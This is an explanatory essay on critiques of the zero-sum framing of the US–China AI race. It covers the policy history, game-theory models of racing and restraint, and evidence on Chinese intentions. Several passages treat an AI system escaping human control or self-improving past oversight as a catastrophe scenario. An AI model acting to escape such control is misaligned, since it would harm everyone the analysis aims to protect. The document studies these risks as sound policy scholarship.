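# The critique of zero-sum framing in the US–China AI race

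## The race framing and the case against it

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in artificial intelligence. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, compare the contest to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The opening lines do not name China, but a later heading about countering Chinese influence in international bodies strongly suggests that China is the competitor.

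American politicians and companies have described AI as a race with China for most of a decade, and a loose group of researchers, analysts and former officials has objected for almost as long. They mainly dispute the assumption that the contest is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Game theorists define a zero-sum contest more exactly as one in which the two sides' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. No outcome can then be better for both sides than another, so they have nothing to bargain over.

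Dominance fits that definition, since two countries cannot both dominate, but much of the rest of the plan does not. A few lines later, the signatories predict new materials and drugs, and a drug that an American laboratory discovers with AI can also cure patients in Shanghai. An accident that hurts everyone doesn't fit either, because in a zero-sum game each loss is somebody's gain. The zero-sum description therefore covers part of what the plan is about, and much of the dispute is over how large that part is.

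A few terms recur on both sides of the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some people expect the first country to build either one to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals, which would make second place worth very little. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly American limits on selling advanced chips to China. A security dilemma, an older idea from international relations, occurs when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure.

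### How the race became official

American fear of losing to China on AI dates from July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted to build a "first-mover advantage", and aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. It also wrote at length about economic growth, an aging population, medical care and pollution, and it admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips. The text supports reading the plan as a declaration of a race, as an American defense planner might, or as an industrial program, as a Chinese provincial official might.

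Washington mostly took the first reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," the commissioners wrote in 2021 in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. Their final report, quoted by The Washington Times (2021), called China "an AI peer in many areas" and insisted that the United States must win. The commissioners asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The report did much to make "winning" an official aim, but it was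 less zero-sum than its slogans. The commissioners also held that America could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, a point that South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* put near the top.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, an analyst who had helped translate the 2017 Chinese plan into English, traces the controls to two ideas. The first was compute governance, a proposal developed among AI safety researchers that restricting computing hardware is a practical way to control what people do with AI. The second was to find a choke point, a component that a rival cannot make for itself, and withhold it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,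 and many Washington think tanks favored this second approach.

According to Triolo, compute governance began as a worry about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. During 2021 and 2022 it narrowed to China, as a state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The idea of decisive strategic advantage changed in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it while asking what happens when AI developers work openly or in secret, and policymakers later applied it to great powers. Triolo opposes the chip controls and rejects officials' stated reason for them, military use of the chips, which he thinks rests on a misunderstanding of how Chinese AI companies work. His account is better evidence of where the ideas came from than of why officials acted on them.

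By 2024, the race had a specific goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the race to AGI. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI and acquire it.

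Under the Trump administration, "winning" acquired a second meaning. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was close. For Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as Transformer quotes him. The two goals conflict over chip exports. Trying to reach AGI first is a reason to keep chips away from Chinese laboratories, but spreading American technology is a reason to sell chips to them. The White House plan contains elements of both, with sections on enforcing export controls and on exporting American AI to allies and partners. The second goal is also less zero-sum. Only one party can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Countries compete for market share too, but the market can grow, and a company in Brazil can run a Chinese model on American chips.

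### The first critics

In an early critique, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. They thought a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They proposed looking for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would favor collaboration.

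The following year, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang 2019) raised a more basic objection, that it was unclear what it would mean for a country to win at AI. Pascal and Hwang described machine learning as a toolbox, with uses from recognizing objects in pictures to composing music. They were responding to the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who had said in a debate that America was losing the AI arms race, a framing they called "wrong and counterproductive". They still wanted the United States to lead, and to stay ahead of its rivals in military AI, but they worried that an arms-race mentality would make it harder to share data and software for purposes such as disaster response, and would crowd out official talks on AI in nuclear command. Their expectation that AI would bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future has held up poorly.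 By 2026, even analysts who dislike race talk were naming cyberattack as an area where the United States needs a lead.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security tested the phrase "arms race" against its scholarly definition. That definition, from the political scientist Michael Wallace, requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival states at once. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is a share and Wallace's test concerns growth, but it still supports Scharre's argument, because doubling the AI money in a single year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of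 the whole budget.

Scharre's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. Most AI investment was private and did not go into weapons, so a race between two economies would not register on Wallace's scale, and Scharre thought countries might well be in such a technology race. On the military side, he saw a security dilemma. If one state automates its forces to react faster, others must automate to keep up, until humans lose control of the pace of battle. Fear of falling behind could also push armed forces to field AI before they had tested it. As an example of haste, he cited the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows the danger of haste but not how much haste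 rivalry would cause. Scharre advised governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race was under way, since the claim itself encourages shortcuts.

### Four claims in one

Objections have multiplied since. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the literature and found critics arguing that the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities, serves technology firms and defense contractors, feeds militarization and undermines cooperation. Critics usually present such charges together, but the four most important are easier to assess separately, because they rest on different kinds of evidence and some could be true while others are false.

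*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues at the greatest length that the contest is not zero-sum and has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but AI capabilities keep accumulating, and rivals catch up with the leader. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed competitors that models could improve a lot by using more computation to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Rivals can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of its ability cheaply. A lasting victory would therefore require the leader to conquer or disable the loser, or to threaten it with annihilation, and the two law professors doubt that anyone means this by winning. They allow for one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that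 produces better AI. If that process compounds fast enough, the leader could pull ahead permanently. They expect limits on hardware and electricity to constrain it, and much of their case against a lasting lead depends on that prediction. Even if the contest has no end, it could still be zero-sum, as when two firms compete for decades over the same customers.

One objection to the race framing is that China is not running the race Washington describes. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously but want it in factories and hospitals more than they want to be first to AGI. This claim has to be checked against Chinese policy documents and spending.

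Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that talk of a race helps to create one. American companies publicly tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will hold an irreversible advantage. If China's leaders believe this, they have reason to spend heavily on catching up, or to stop the leader by force, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Americans then take China's reaction as proof that they were right. Werner cites the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024, but that was the third such round of state investment in a decade, and the earlier rounds came before the 2022 US export controls. The effect of the rhetoric is also hard to separate from that of the controls, which gave Beijing a reason to build its own chips whatever anyone said. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, says "we may never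 know" whether China would have invested on this scale without American restrictions.

The framing weakens safety and blocks cooperation. Some officials have said openly that they would trade safety for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend). On cooperation, Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Action Plan came out, said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for an American slogan to affect a Chinese policy debate. The two governments still took up AI at their summits in 2026.

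Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Even if China is indifferent to AGI today, American race talk might change that. The claim about China would then stop being true because the claim about self-fulfilling talk was right. And even if the contest is zero-sum, racing could still make both countries' systems less safe, and the argument would then be over whether winning justified the added risk.

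### Who denies the race, and who only the zero-sum part

Critics often blur the claim that there is no race with the claim that there is a race but both sides can lose it. Arbel and Tokson come closest to denying that there is a race, and even they think an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in any other global industry. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, separates how people behave from what their situation rewards. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament in the relevant sense. Likewise, companies and governments may be going as fast as they can when doing so does not serve even their selfish interests.

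Pascal and Hwang, Scharre, and Werner all accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI. Werner goes furthest. She agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and she wants tight security around the trained models that give America its lead. She rejects the winner-take-all rhetoric because she thinks it feeds an escalation that could end in war, possibly over Taiwan. Because she already accepts the rivalry, evidence that China is competing hard would weaken her argument only if Washington were also lagging behind, the one case in which she thinks sounding the alarm might make sense.

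### The reply

Defenders of competition answer that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. China's State Council wrote about seizing the "strategic initiative" in AI in 2017, before the NSCAI existed and five years before the chip controls. On this view, China's ambition did not come from American speeches and would persist even if they were more careful.

Defenders of the race framing also have a point that losing would harm the United States even if both countries benefit from AI, because military power is relative. If AI makes both countries richer and better armed but helps China more, the United States would be weaker in a crisis. Chan, who rejects the race framing, still says that it would be bad for America if China were first to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos and could try it out on American defenses. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international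 affairs institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for at least these two countries. The risks may also be unequal, since the United States will have spent too much on data centers if it races and the believers in decisive strategic advantage are wrong, but might never recover if it holds back and they are right. That comparison leaves out the chance that racing itself causes a catastrophe, which is why some defenders add that a comfortable lead would give the country more time to work on safety.

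The reply does not make the whole contest zero-sum. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for relative advantage for decades while sharing an interest in avoiding nuclear war. Similarly, two countries that each want the better cyberweapon can both want AI systems to stay under human control. But the reply does leave anyone who wants America to slow down with the hard question of what would stop China from using the time to get ahead.

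## What models and strategic arguments show

Calling the AI contest zero-sum is a claim about what each country gains and loses in every outcome. A simple game with invented payoffs can illustrate this. In it, the United States and China each choose to race toward advanced AI or to restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

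| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose American leaders think China will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p to them on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Neither state gains by changing course alone, whether both are restraining themselves or both are racing.

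If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the other state restrains itself. This is more than the 4p from restraint, whatever p is. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races regardless of what it expects from the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Neither game is zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 8 if both states restrain themselves and to 4 if both race, so the states can gain or lose together.

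A framing can change behavior in two ways. Leaders who hear that the winner takes everything will expect more from racing alone, and may come to see a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who hear that the other side is already racing will lower their estimate of p, and below 2/3 they will race too, even if the prize hasn't changed. Fear of losing also raises the amount of trust leaders need before they will hold back. If the state left behind gets −2 instead of 0, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Leaders who believe the lone racer's payoff is 5 are correct if that is the actual payoff.

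Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the US–China contest looks like a stag hunt. One country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and both would gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes such as escalating because one side overestimates the other. This is a good argument about commerce. But whether a game is a stag hunt depends on the order of its payoffs, which here depends partly on the value of a military lead, and we can't infer that value from two countries being able to run the same model.

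### A zero-sum prize with a shared disaster

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concedes much more to defenders of racing. Its model treats the prize as strictly zero-sum, so the winner of the race to superintelligence gains W and the loser loses W. But the winner has a probability q of losing control of its AI, in which case both sides get −D. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds it alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative if q is greater than W/(W + D), so a state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too.

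In the model, the probability of doom needed for deterrence is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 percent if they are equally large. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, he argued, but building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate. Ash thought deterrence would therefore need a probability of doom well above 50 percent. In the model, this holds only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. Some leaders may see it that way. One commenter noted that a leader who hopes AI will let him live almost forever could put a very high value on getting it soon.

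Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organization RAND, derive a similar condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two identical countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less work on reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war. If only one accelerates, the other still builds AGI with probability x, which is less than one half.

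Suppose coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and a cautious country has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x, a gain worth (1/2 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, as in the stag hunt. The paper's title names only one of these two cases. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain is 2, so mutual caution can hold if the shared cost is above 2.

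Zero-sum thinking does fit part of the model. The countries' payoffs add up to A + B if both are cautious, and to A + B − 2c in every other case. So once one country has accelerated, the rest of the contest is zero-sum, because both will bear the harm c anyway and only who comes first is undecided. This depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that future work could change. If two racers are more dangerous than one, a country has some reason not to accelerate even after the other has.

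Other recent models give similar results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question, as they note in *The Selfish Moratorium*, from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven.

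### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016), models the claim that rivalry weakens safety. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

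The enmity parameter, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team receives a payoff of 1 − e when a rival builds a working AI first. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Even then the game isn't zero-sum, because a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

In the model, when no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ = 1, the largest possible advantage in skill equals the most a team could gain by dropping all precautions. With two teams, the chance of disaster is then 50 percent if e = 1 and zero if e = 0.5. So if talk of a zero-sum race makes the two countries more hostile, the model predicts less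 safety. It doesn't show that such talk has this effect, and its teams can't choose to stay out of the race.

One result is a problem for critics who want more openness. If the same two teams, at full enmity, know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader can see how close its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

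People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The players were not governments, but the result is a reason to worry about telling both countries that they are falling behind.

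American AI companies may also rush because they are competing with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership. They pass through the most dangerous period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in 18 months. If one rule bound all three, it would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the modeled companies would move at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't prove that competition causes the haste, but it suggests that American companies might cut corners to beat one another even if Washington never mentioned China.

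### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Chinese espionage would either let China keep up or, if it failed, give China more reason to use force.

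A project that got past this danger would face two more. An AI that could defeat every army and every rival AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving engineers little time to learn to control it. And whoever did control it would have as much power over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer joint restraint and that they face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, joint racing is worth 1, and a lone racer gets 2 while the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold in the earlier game was two in three, and the difference comes entirely from the payoffs, which are only illustrative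 in both cases. They also say that a state would choose to build superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it didn't. Their argument applies only to racing to superintelligence, so a government that wants a general technological lead over China can accept all of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. At first each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a lone racer gets 4 while the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and aligning AI with its owners' intentions removes only one of them, leaving others such as deliberate misuse and preventive war. Laws and institutions also need time to adapt, and if AI improves twice as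 fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. They add that tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping.

They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance. An AI might have to be far ahead of its rivals to overpower them, and a losing rival can steal the model or sabotage the data center. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense. With these payoffs, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so anyone with the slightest doubt about the rival should still race. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they also argue that cooperation would bring its own benefits. Their case depends on those benefits or on an even lower payoff for racing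 alone.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may be overtaken, may set off a war, or may lose control of AI. The first danger exists only because the countries are rivals, so the argument accepts part of the zero-sum picture and adds the risks of war and loss of control, which that picture leaves out. They are less certain about the risk of war than Katzke and Futerman are. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But clear signs that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself could change that. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

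### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner, whose essay helped make AGI the goal of the race, draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, because the leader can "cash in" part of it by stopping to do more safety work. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the winner safer, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but more hostility makes it less safe, which supports the critics.

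Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Only this last objection is specific to one government.

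Aschenbrenner also rejects arms control, arguing that any agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race because a country could gain so much by breaking it. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a country breaks an agreement only if it suspects the other of doing so, which makes verification more important than punishment. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible for now because the largest data centers are easy to see, though they admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make it harder.

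Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". As Katzke and Futerman quote him, he hopes this will lead to an "eternal 1991", which seems to mean making permanent the dominance democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. His argument is partly about who wins, which would matter even to people who care equally about both countries if democracies are less likely than authoritarian states to abuse such power. A coalition might also spread the power among several governments. But neither point makes the plan less alarming to Beijing, and Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase "eternal 1991" as a reason for China and Russia to fear for their security.

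Researchers disagree about whether fast progress is destabilizing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, China has less to fear from an American lead, and the United States has less to gain from it.

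### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line and that speeding up helps competitors. For example, Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs.

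In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. His comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the American lead may be longer.

A three-month pause adds little safety. In Gan's model, a month of ordinary safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent. A leader that paused for three months would lower it by about 23 percent and use up its whole lead. The common rule in the same model adds 51 months. Defenders can reply that this is a reason to lengthen the lead, for example with export controls, and a one-year pause would lower the later danger by about 64 percent. These percentages depend on untested assumptions,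 but on almost any assumptions a lead of a few months gives far less time than an agreement that lasts for years.

Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead matter. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the project's forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All of the update's forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In Gan's model of what follows, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished.

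The rival would still finish three months later, unless the leader acted to stop it or kept accelerating beyond that point. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to slow the leader, and they think a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the faster self-improvement runs, the more likely it is that no government ends up in control. The new forecasts weaken the argument that self-improving AI is too distant to matter, but they don't show whether the leader could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance.

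### The assumptions that decide the dispute

Whether to race or hold back depends most on how likely a race is to end in disaster for both countries, and on how bad that would be compared with losing. Expecting AGI soon doesn't settle the question. In the RAND model, when AGI is close, the prize for winning and the harm to both countries matter more than any profits along the way, which strengthens the case for racing if the prize is larger and the case for restraint if the harm is. Restraint would also require the two governments to see the danger in similar terms. If Washington put the risk of losing control at 20 percent and Beijing put it at 1 percent, Beijing could be in a prisoner's dilemma while Washington was in a stag hunt, and Washington would have no reason to expect Beijing to hold back.

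Both the appeal and the danger of racing also depend on how much a short lead is worth. If a lead of a few months can bring lasting dominance, the prize is enormous, but a rival also has a very strong reason to attack first. If it can't, the temptation to race and the danger of war both shrink, and the contest looks more like ordinary competition in technology and arms.

The remaining assumption is about how the rival would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. They also consider a deterrence proposal in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence. This might slow both sides for a while, but they worry that it could lead to missile strikes on data centers. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain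 to.

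## What documents and spending show about who is racing

A game-theory model can assume that both countries want to reach AGI first. Testing that assumption for China requires knowing what its leaders and companies say they want, what they pay for, and what they would do if they had more chips.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which became a chapter in a 2026 book, argues that China isn't racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had co-written the 2018 warning about race talk, compared the American story of a race for global dominance with the way people in China discuss AI. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

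*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he claims that China isn't trying to reach that point first. He also worried about leaders who disagree over what superintelligence could do, and asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had held very different ideas of what a nuclear bomb does.

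*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, based much of her article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, on the study. She discloses that the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the center where she is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Liu lists among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China. Because its money has gone to people on both sides of this argument, readers can't tell from the disclosure which way to discount the article.

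### What China says and spends

Liu relies mainly on the AI+ Initiative, which she calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for its AI strategy. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aims are to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an aging population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. Even this may not refer to AGI in the usual sense, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses rather than one that matches people at most tasks. In a *People's Daily* article, the state planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country lasting dominance.

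Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found a similar pattern when they reviewed Chinese policy for The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers did not believe AGI was imminent. They found that the government was helping companies of all sizes get data and computing power, and saw no signs of a large state project to build AGI. Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which she considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt.

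Chinese AI developers also spend far less than American ones. Liu reports that Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares a Chinese start-up with one of the best-funded American laboratories and leaves out larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba. But the American industry as a whole still outspends the Chinese one, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers.

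The spending gap is harder to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. American export controls are meant to cause that shortage. Low spending could therefore mean that China doesn't much want AGI, or equally that it wants AGI but can't buy the chips. The policy documents are better evidence of intent, since chip controls don't stop a government from announcing a goal.

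By some of the same measures, the US government would not appear to be racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race to superintelligence. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is among American companies.

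In a March 2026 commentary, which UDLAP's *China Is Running Multiple AI Races* summarizes, Kyle Chan says that Chinese companies are running several other races, competing on efficiency, on adoption, and on putting AI into physical products. Brookings says the United States leads in large models and software agents, and China in physical AI. Each could keep its lead for years, with American companies selling the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology around the world.

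This is good evidence against a shared sprint to AGI, but not against rivalry. Trump's officials define winning as getting the world to run on American technology, so the more China concentrates on adoption, the more it competes with them. A Chinese company that gives away a capable model does this directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have already influenced OpenAI's decisions about what to release.

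### Signs of a rival

China's leaders want to be ahead in AI. In 2017 they set a goal of leading the world by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI is a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

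Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, concludes that Party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The quotations don't support so strong a conclusion. A country that has lost access to foreign chips has reason to make its own, whether or not it wants to dominate others. At the same 2025 meeting, Xi also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and rule changes because its internal debates are closed.

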